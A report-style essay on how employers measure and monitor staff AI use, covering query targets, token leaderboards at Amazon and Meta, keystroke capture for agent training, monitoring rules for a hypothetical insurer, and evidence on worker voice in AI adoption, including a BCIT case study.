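*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after a Chinese medical-device company set a target for AI use. In March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 staff outside production, but after a month only 14.8% had tried it. It then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning, and after repeated failures they were fined about 2% of average monthly pay.

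By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant, so the target got people to try it. It also led them to pad their query counts. In a typical month, 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and only 5% submitted more than 220. Queries clustered before the monthly deadline, and 31% either repeated an earlier query or were unrelated to work.

In July the company halved the target at 19 branches. Others followed later, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target reduced the average employee's queries by about 29 a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see, sold 7% more. That figure covers only eight branches, and the switching dates weren't random, so it is less certain than the fall in repeated and off-task queries. The study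 can't show how the company would have done with no target.

To measure the padding, Gong and colleagues linked the full text of every query, which the company stored, to personnel records. Headquarters hadn't looked at anyone's queries before it lowered the target. It acted on complaints, passed on by branches, that 200 queries took too long.

Leaderboards can encourage the same behaviour, which technology workers call "tokenmaxxing". Amazon shut down Kirorank, an internal ranking of staff by activity on its AI developer platform, after some employees had set agents to do unnecessary tasks to climb it. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, describes an October memo in which Amazon called measures such as token use "deeply flawed". The company still considered them appropriate if people used them with care, because they had correlated well with results.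 Even if that correlation is real, managers may learn little from it about any one engineer, since teams whose work suits AI will probably both use it more and deliver more. The correlation can also weaken once people start using AI just to raise their scores.

A better idea in the same memo is that engineers who find that AI doesn't help their work should write down why and tell their manager. Amazon promises to treat this as a finding and not hold it against them. An insurer could do the same with claims handlers who rarely use the AI, and it would need only a team's total usage to know when to start asking for reasons.

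Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on American press reports, describes a leaderboard that one Meta employee built of the 250 heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 staff. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 108,000 a second, so agents must have accounted for nearly all of it. Meta's head of human resources had earlier told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of appraisals in 2026.

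Amazon said that Kirorank had never been a formal or approved tool, and Meta's leaderboard was one person's project. Even an employer that does not want to rank people by their AI use therefore needs to restrict who can see usage by name.

The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on their use of AI in appraisals but gives no credit for the time it saves them, as Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. This removes one incentive to rush, because a claims handler offered a bonus for saved minutes could earn it by skipping her checks.

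### What people do when their AI use is visible

Usage targets push people to overuse AI, but being watched can also lead them to underuse it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers to identify the object in each of 50 blurred images. They first chose an answer, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that scores from a human resources specialist would affect who got a second job at double the pay.

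The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Showing the specialist how often workers switched reduced switching from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, which is between one and two extra mistakes in every 50 images. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation.

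The workers held back even though they knew the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be next time. Almog told some of them that he had assured the specialist of their good records, but that didn't help. Their choices suggested they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. The fear had some basis, because when returning workers rated each other, they penalised three accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

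In Almog's model, rewarding AI use can reduce accuracy as much as penalising it. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* the AI's accuracy. If she cares only about being right, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If her evaluator penalises switching, she switches only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty expressed in points of accuracy. With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at 10 points, she keeps answers she is 75% to 85% sure of, although the AI is more likely to be right. If the evaluator rewards AI use, *λ* is negative, and she may abandon an answer she is 90% sure of.

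The experiment involved a half-hour job for a stranger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an insurer. A handler whose manager knows her work might worry less about appearances, or she might worry more because her career is at stake. But the model still gives the insurer a good reason to keep individual override rates from the people who write appraisals, whether those people prefer high rates or low ones.

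### Recording work to train agents

Employers can also use records of people's work to teach AI agents to do the same work. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesperson said Meta wouldn't use the data for performance reviews, The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports.

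Meta's employees couldn't at first opt out of a programme that recorded their activity to produce data for AI. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme that month and had not resumed it two months later. The company indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

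Meta's promise about performance reviews, even if it was sincere, did nothing to prevent this. Collecting less would have limited the damage.

In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over how it had chosen people for about 8,000 layoffs. They claim that Meta relied partly on keystroke and activity data, dashboards of token use and algorithmic rankings, and that this counted against people on medical or parental leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Meta replied that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

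These are only allegations, but the problem they describe is easy to reproduce. An employee who uses AI as much as her colleagues when she is working, but takes six months' leave, will have half their total for the year. Having a manager decide doesn't necessarily fix this, because a manager who sees a ranking may simply follow it.

### Where monitoring is justified

If somebody steals a claims handler's password and downloads 4,000 claims overnight, the insurer needs a log of what was done under her name to stop the theft and to clear her. Logs can also protect her if a claimant's ceiling collapses, when she may need to prove that she overrode the AI and that somebody reversed her decision. In more dangerous jobs, an alarm that detects when a lift technician has stopped moving could save his life.

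Monitoring can also make workloads fairer and help workers who are under pressure. Counts by type of claim might reveal that two handlers take most of the refusals. An insurance administrator told Gallup about a supervisor who can see everyone's emails and offers help when a deadline is close, and called this "a really good system of support". A telecoms technician described close monitoring without such help, at a company that tracks how hard its drivers press the brake pedal and sends out a daily report.

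Each of these reasons justifies only some of the data. Security requires a record of who opened which claim, so that an investigator can check it when something looks wrong, but not a log of keystrokes or a daily report to a line manager. Counting difficult claims makes workloads fairer only if managers use the counts to share out the claims rather than to raise everyone's targets.

### Rules for the insurer

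The OECD recommends consulting workers before introducing these tools. TUAC, which wants stronger protection and full bargaining rights, welcomes its advice that firms tell workers how to seek "explanation, review and redress". Besides respecting the legal limits on automated decisions, the insurer could agree on these rules with the handlers:

1. Each kind of data has one written purpose, and any new use needs the agreement of the handlers' representatives.
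2. The insurer collects as little as that purpose allows. It records overrides but not keystrokes, and deletes prompts after 30 days unless the law or an open investigation requires it to keep them.
3. Nobody ranks or appraises individuals using safety logs. Managers see figures for the whole team.
4. Every handler can see her own data and who has looked at it, and can have mistakes corrected.
5. All monitoring ends after twelve months unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.
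6. Two managers and two elected handlers review the rules every quarter, along with the list of people who have opened named records.

The ban on ranking will not last if anyone can add a filter by name. The insurer should therefore store names separately from the timings and overrides. Only an investigator outside the claims department should be able to link the two, and only if the reason is recorded.

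The hardest case is a handler who approves every answer within three seconds. The insurer can't ignore her, because claimants may lose money they are owed. The system's owner should first check whether the whole team is rushing, which would suggest a problem with the workload or the screen. If only a few people are rushing, the investigator can open the named records, tell the handler, and review some of her claims with her. Any discipline should depend on the mistakes she made in those claims, not on how quickly she approved the answers.

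This is slower than a dashboard, and a careless handler might go unnoticed for a few weeks. Managers can reduce that risk by reading a sample of each handler's decisions and discussing it with them, as many did before the software arrived.

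## Whether these programmes protect worker agency

The rules on monitoring stop managers from using data against the handlers, but they don't give the handlers more say in how the insurer uses AI. The same is true of several earlier steps, such as giving reviewers plenty of time or counting every minute in a pilot, because somebody else can still make all the decisions. Few studies have followed a whole programme to see how much control its workers ended up with, so the evidence comes mostly from broader surveys, a handful of experiments and some public disputes.

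### How much say workers have

The American Job Quality Study, in which Gallup and its partners asked more than 18,000 workers about monitoring, also measured the voice gap, the share of workers who have less influence over a decision than they think they should. Gallup reports that 12% had a lot of influence over which new technology their workplace adopted and 25% had some, while 71% thought they and their coworkers should have at least some. The voice gap was 55% for technology adoption, compared with 69% for pay and 48% for working conditions.

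The share of workers who wanted more influence over technology than they had hardly varied with age, and it was a majority at every level of education. It varied more with monitoring, from 45% among workers who were not monitored to 61% among those whose employers used technology to monitor them "a lot".

Job satisfaction rose with influence over technology. Of the workers with a lot of say, 58% were highly satisfied, against 24% of those with none. But senior people tend to have more say as well as better pay, more interesting work and nicer offices, so the difference in satisfaction may come from those advantages rather than from influence over technology.

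Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) partly addressed this problem in a paper for the Upjohn Institute, one of the study's partners. After they adjusted for industry, occupation and many other worker and job characteristics, people with larger voice gaps were still less satisfied, more anxious and more likely to feel physically unsafe. This analysis is better, but it uses the same survey, so it doesn't provide independent evidence. However, Díaz‐Linhart, Kochan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Voice Gap Influence Workers’ Job Attitudes and Well‐Being?*, had already surveyed 1,307 other American workers. According to Gallup's summary, larger gaps in that survey were associated with more burnout and a stronger wish to leave.

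The results are weak evidence of how much say workers have over AI agents. The questions were about new technology in general, so some respondents were probably thinking of a new till or a scheduling app. The first results are also more than a year old, as Marketplace's *How much say do workers have over the tech* (2025) covered them in August 2025.

Employers should be careful about using the voice gap as a target. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan found that workers with a union had larger gaps over technology than workers without one, partly because they wanted more input. Suppose a claims handler has a little influence and expects only a little, so she has no voice gap. Her colleagues then elect representatives, and she gains some influence but starts to expect a lot. She now has a gap, although her position has improved. An employer could also close the gap by persuading its staff to expect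 nothing. Employers should therefore track how much influence workers have as well as how far it falls short of what they want.

### Whether participation helps

The most striking figures come from the weakest evidence, a survey by the staffing company Adecco of 40,500 workers in 36 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *The Adecco Group Survey Links Job Redesign to AI Adaptability* (2026) reports that 96% of those involved in redesigning their work said they were willing to adapt to change, compared with 29% of those who weren't involved. A summary of the announcement by Adecco Group (2026) even said that training, worker involvement and leadership "determine success of AI adoption".

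The survey can't show that involving workers makes them more willing to adapt. Suppose half the people in an office of 100 are already willing. Managers ask for volunteers for a redesign workshop, and 28 of the willing and 2 of the unwilling come forward. Even if the workshop changes nobody's mind, a survey afterwards would find 93% of participants willing to adapt, against 31% of everyone else, which is nearly Adecco's result. This is *reverse causation*, because willingness led to involvement. A comparison between offices can mislead through *selection*. If better managers both consult their staff and give them reasonable hours, some of the benefit of those hours will look like an effect of consultation.

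Adecco didn't say how many people were in each group, and everyone rated themselves. Willingness to adapt is also an odd measure of success for workers. A handler might be very willing to adapt because she expects to lose her job otherwise.

The OECD has surveyed workers and employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries about AI. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that workers had better outcomes where employers trained and consulted them. These surveys are more useful than Adecco's because the OECD doesn't sell staffing, and it asked about performance and working conditions. But they have the same two problems. They also date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and they covered only people who were still employed. About four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, but that figure leaves out anyone who had lost a job to AI.

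Random assignment removes these problems. Gallup cites an experiment in which Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly chose work groups in a Chinese factory to hold a different kind of meeting. For 20 minutes a week over six weeks, workers in these groups discussed their work and set their own goals while the supervisor mostly listened. Their productivity rose by about a tenth compared with the other groups, and the difference lasted for weeks after the meetings ended. This is good evidence that having a voice can change how people work. But the workers had a say over their goals, not over which machines the factory bought, and we can't tell from the rise in output whether their jobs got better.

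Legal rights to a voice seem to have smaller effects. In 1991 Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared firms that the law covered with firms it didn't. Productivity rose slightly, and job quality improved a little at most. The economists concluded that the arrangements mainly helped employers and workers share information and gave workers little extra power. An employer that adds two staff members to its AI committee and changes nothing else would probably see similarly small effects.

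The experiment closest to an AI redesign took place in three German manufacturing firms. The OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes how workers, managers and works council members discussed a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers could alter the simulation in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. The participants agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

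At least in these firms, people who knew the work could find a design that both sides preferred. This matters because employers often assume that any improvement for workers must reduce output. But the gains are only expected, since nobody ran the agreed design in a real factory for a year to see whether they lasted. German managers are also used to needing a works council's consent, so they have more reason to seek a compromise than managers who can act without it. Milanez calls for further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

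An Oxford Internet Institute project on German works councils, which runs until September 2028, may provide better evidence on real AI systems. It combines official records on firms with new surveys of employers. The researchers will still have to account for selection, because firms with works councils tend to be larger than those without.

For now, it seems likely that people work and feel better when they have some say over their work. There is much less evidence that having a say over AI leaves them with more control a year or two later.

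### How employers left workers out in 2026

Most employers don't involve workers much, even by their own account. In a survey of 2,000 top executives in 13 countries, only 39% said they were involving employees directly in job redesign (Adecco Group, *Global study finds widening gap between AI ambition and workforce readiness*, 2026). Some of these may be overstating workers' involvement, since the firms that told the OECD they consulted workers had mainly consulted managers.

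Irish unions complained that they had no part in AI for Care, the government's national strategy for AI in healthcare. The strategy covers clinical care, operations, research and public health, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*. In March, unions representing most of the country's healthcare workers said that the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, had "ploughed ahead" without properly consulting them, as The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy* (2026) reports. The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026) reports that seven months later Kevin Callinan, who leads the public service union Fórsa, told a conference that none of the 30 organisations that had contributed to the strategy represented workers.

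The count comes from Callinan, and some nurses and doctors may have contributed as experts. But experts speak for themselves or their profession, and hospital porters and payroll staff are unlikely to have contributed even in that role. The unions weren't trying to stop AI. In SIPTU's *Healthcare unions express concern about AI policy*, Kevin Figgis, the union's head of health, accepts that the technology has potential in healthcare.

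The Department of Health acknowledged the concerns about staff engagement and welcomed talks between the HSE and the unions, according to RTÉ. The Journal reports that the HSE planned to follow the strategy with an implementation framework. The unions may be able to influence that framework, which will probably affect daily work more than the strategy does. However, they would be joining after the aims had been fixed, which is the stage some of Kaiser Permanente's managers preferred.

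In Canada, several employers have refused to negotiate over AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes disputes in British Columbia involving longshore workers, healthcare workers and teachers. The teachers' union asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and its representative said the employer wouldn't talk about it. Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the provincial labour federation's AI committee, said employers usually argue that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it's moving too fast.

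The argument from speed has some force against clauses that name a product, but not against all clauses. Braunwarth also works for IATSE Local 891, a union of about 10,000 film and theatre workers, whose contract requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool. The contract also protects workers from liability if, for example, a tool they had to use breaches copyright. Braunwarth thinks the parts of this wording that date from 2023 "definitely" need "a revamp" but still work, presumably because they regulate the employer's conduct rather than the software's capabilities.

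Workers who are refused an AI clause may still have some protection. In August an arbitration board in Ontario rejected a union's request that 57 hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. If the board is right, the 14,000 staff affected already have some rights when AI changes their work. They may have to argue about whether a particular tool counts as a technological change, though, because a hospital could easily see a new AI feature as a routine update.

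Office workers without a union can also be left out of important decisions. The designers Cha and colleagues interviewed said managers usually decided which AI tools to adopt, then asked for feedback within limits they had already set. One designer wondered whether adoption was "just checking a box". Leaders tended to judge the tools by efficiency and cost, while some designers worried more about losing skills, or about the hours they spent on failed prompts and corrections, which formal assessments often overlooked.

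Several of these designers asked whether people could decline to use AI without pressure from colleagues or managers. One manager described having to "push" team members who objected to AI on ethical grounds. Another participant wanted workers to control what the company measured and how it reported the results. The study is small, but the designers' complaint is understandable, because workers can be fully consulted and still be overruled if someone else has decided that only speed matters.

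### The critique of token participation

Some critics think this kind of consultation can be worse than none. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they gave people. She classed informing and consulting as tokenism if people had no way to make the authorities act on what they said.

Applied to AI at work, the critique is roughly that workshops make an employer's decision look like the workers' own. In this account, an employer decides to automate a process and then invites staff to workshops. The staff give up their time and explain how the work is really done, which makes the automation easier, but the employer changes only minor details, such as the colour of a button. When somebody objects six months later, managers reply that staff helped to design the system, which makes anyone who resists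 it seem unreasonable.

This can happen even when managers aren't cynical. Cha and colleagues recall an old distinction between two things that employers call efficiency: producing more, and meeting less resistance from workers. Consultation can reduce resistance without improving anyone's job. Adecco's measure, willingness to adapt, suits that purpose rather well, as does EXL's "change management tool".

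Defenders of participation reply that partial influence still changes designs. The workers in Milanez's experiment couldn't ban algorithmic management, but they helped produce a version they preferred. The Kaiser unions got wording that recognises the judgement of staff without clinical licences, though they didn't get a veto. If the insurer's handlers win back the first phone call with claimants, their days will be better even though nobody asked them whether to use AI. Workers who boycott the workshops lose these improvements, and the employer will probably introduce the system anyway.

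Whether these programmes protect worker agency depends largely on what workers give up by taking part. If the handlers' representatives must sign a statement that staff support the system, their colleagues will find it harder to object later. If they can publish their disagreements, keep their right to complain and leave the process when it stops being useful, they give up little except time. That time can matter, because a union with two full-time officials may achieve more by bargaining over pay than by attending forty meetings about software.

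Critics and defenders disagree partly about facts that an outsider could check, such as whether consultation changes what an employer does. If it regularly does, even in modest ways, it isn't merely token, but the critics are right about an employer where three years of workshops have changed nothing.

### Five questions for judging a programme

These questions can help workers, unions, investors or the employer tell the difference. Most employers can give some answer to each one, so it's important to decide beforehand what would count as a good answer.

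| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| When did the employer ask workers? | Dated minutes from before it set the aim or signed a contract | A staff survey after launch |
| What changed as a result? | Two dated versions of the target state, with changes that match workers' comments | The number of comments or workshops |
| Who can refuse or override? | Named people with that power, and records of when they used it | A policy that "humans remain in control" |
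| Has a complaint ever succeeded? | A decision the employer reversed, and the number of complaints it received | A complaints address |
| What did the employer measure a year later? | The same questions on autonomy, pace and influence as before the change | Usage figures, or satisfaction alone |

The second question is the hardest to answer with paperwork alone, because an employer can't easily invent a change to a system that people use every day, whereas it can hold an early meeting and ignore what was said. Somebody should still ask the workers whether they wanted the change, since managers sometimes include a bad idea in the first draft so that removing it later looks like a concession.

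The answers to the third and fourth questions need some interpretation. If nobody has ever used an override, the AI may be very accurate or people may be afraid to overrule it, and planted errors can help distinguish the two. A team of twelve may have no successful complaints because it has had no serious problems, but at a company with 5,000 staff, it's more likely that people don't trust the process. One success out of 200 complaints isn't very reassuring either.

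For the last question, the employer should try to include people who have left. If the handlers who most disliked the new workflow resign within a year, the average score of those who remain may rise even though nobody's job has improved. If a similar team kept the old workflow, comparing the two would help. Few employers seem to do anything like this. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Design and AI Adoption* (2026), which introduces eight British case studies, describes rushed experiments, patchy governance and a lack of rigorous evaluation as common in AI adoption.

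In the first year, an employer can't yet have measured results a year later, so its answers don't need to be perfect. But it can already have consulted workers early, named the people who can override the system and recorded a baseline. If it has done none of these, its later answers are unlikely to be much good.

### Testing one programme

The British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), a Canadian college, has an AI council meant to ensure that it adopts AI ethically and responsibly. Phan Nay's account of BCIT's negotiations with the Faculty and Staff Association, which has about 1,800 members, gives enough detail to apply the test.

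**When did the employer ask workers?** The council's members come from different levels of the college's leadership. There is no sign that management asked the union for its views before setting up the council. The union itself raised AI in contract talks that began in October 2025.

None of the union's three proposals on AI went into the agreement that the two sides ratified in May 2026. The union wanted to add AI to the contract's existing language on technological change, along with principles to protect employees. It also wanted a joint committee, and a rule that BCIT would disclose any AI used for surveillance and have a person review AI decisions on hiring or discipline. The union's president, Colin Jones, said that AI hadn't been a top priority and that the union chose not to hold up a settlement over it.

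**Who can refuse or override?** The third proposal would have given employees a contractual right to human review of some decisions. Without that right, they depend on the college's own policies. Teachers may still have a lot of control over how they use AI in their own classrooms, as college teachers usually do, but little influence on what the college buys.

Neither side mentioned a complaint that had succeeded. Jones said the union was ready to use the tools it had, which include the existing language on technological change. The Ontario board's reasoning suggests that such language may already cover AI, but its decision doesn't bind anyone in British Columbia. BCIT's staff would learn more about their position from a successful grievance than from the council's aims.

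Chris Hudson, the college's vice-president of people, culture and inclusion, described the council's purpose but gave no results, so it is unclear what the college measured a year later. Surveying staff now about their autonomy and influence would at least provide a baseline.

On this evidence, the council gives workers very little influence. This may be too harsh, because its members may talk to staff informally and the public record is short. But the council seems to have made it easier to refuse a joint committee, because Hudson mentioned it when he explained why AI didn't belong in the contract. Critics of token participation fear something similar, although in this case workers weren't on the council at all.

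Hudson said things might be different in "three or four or five years", when the parties negotiate again. By then the college will probably have chosen many of its AI systems and built courses and office routines around them. The college could give the union a list of the AI tools it uses today, or add two elected members of staff to the council before choosing the next tool, without having to predict the future of AI.
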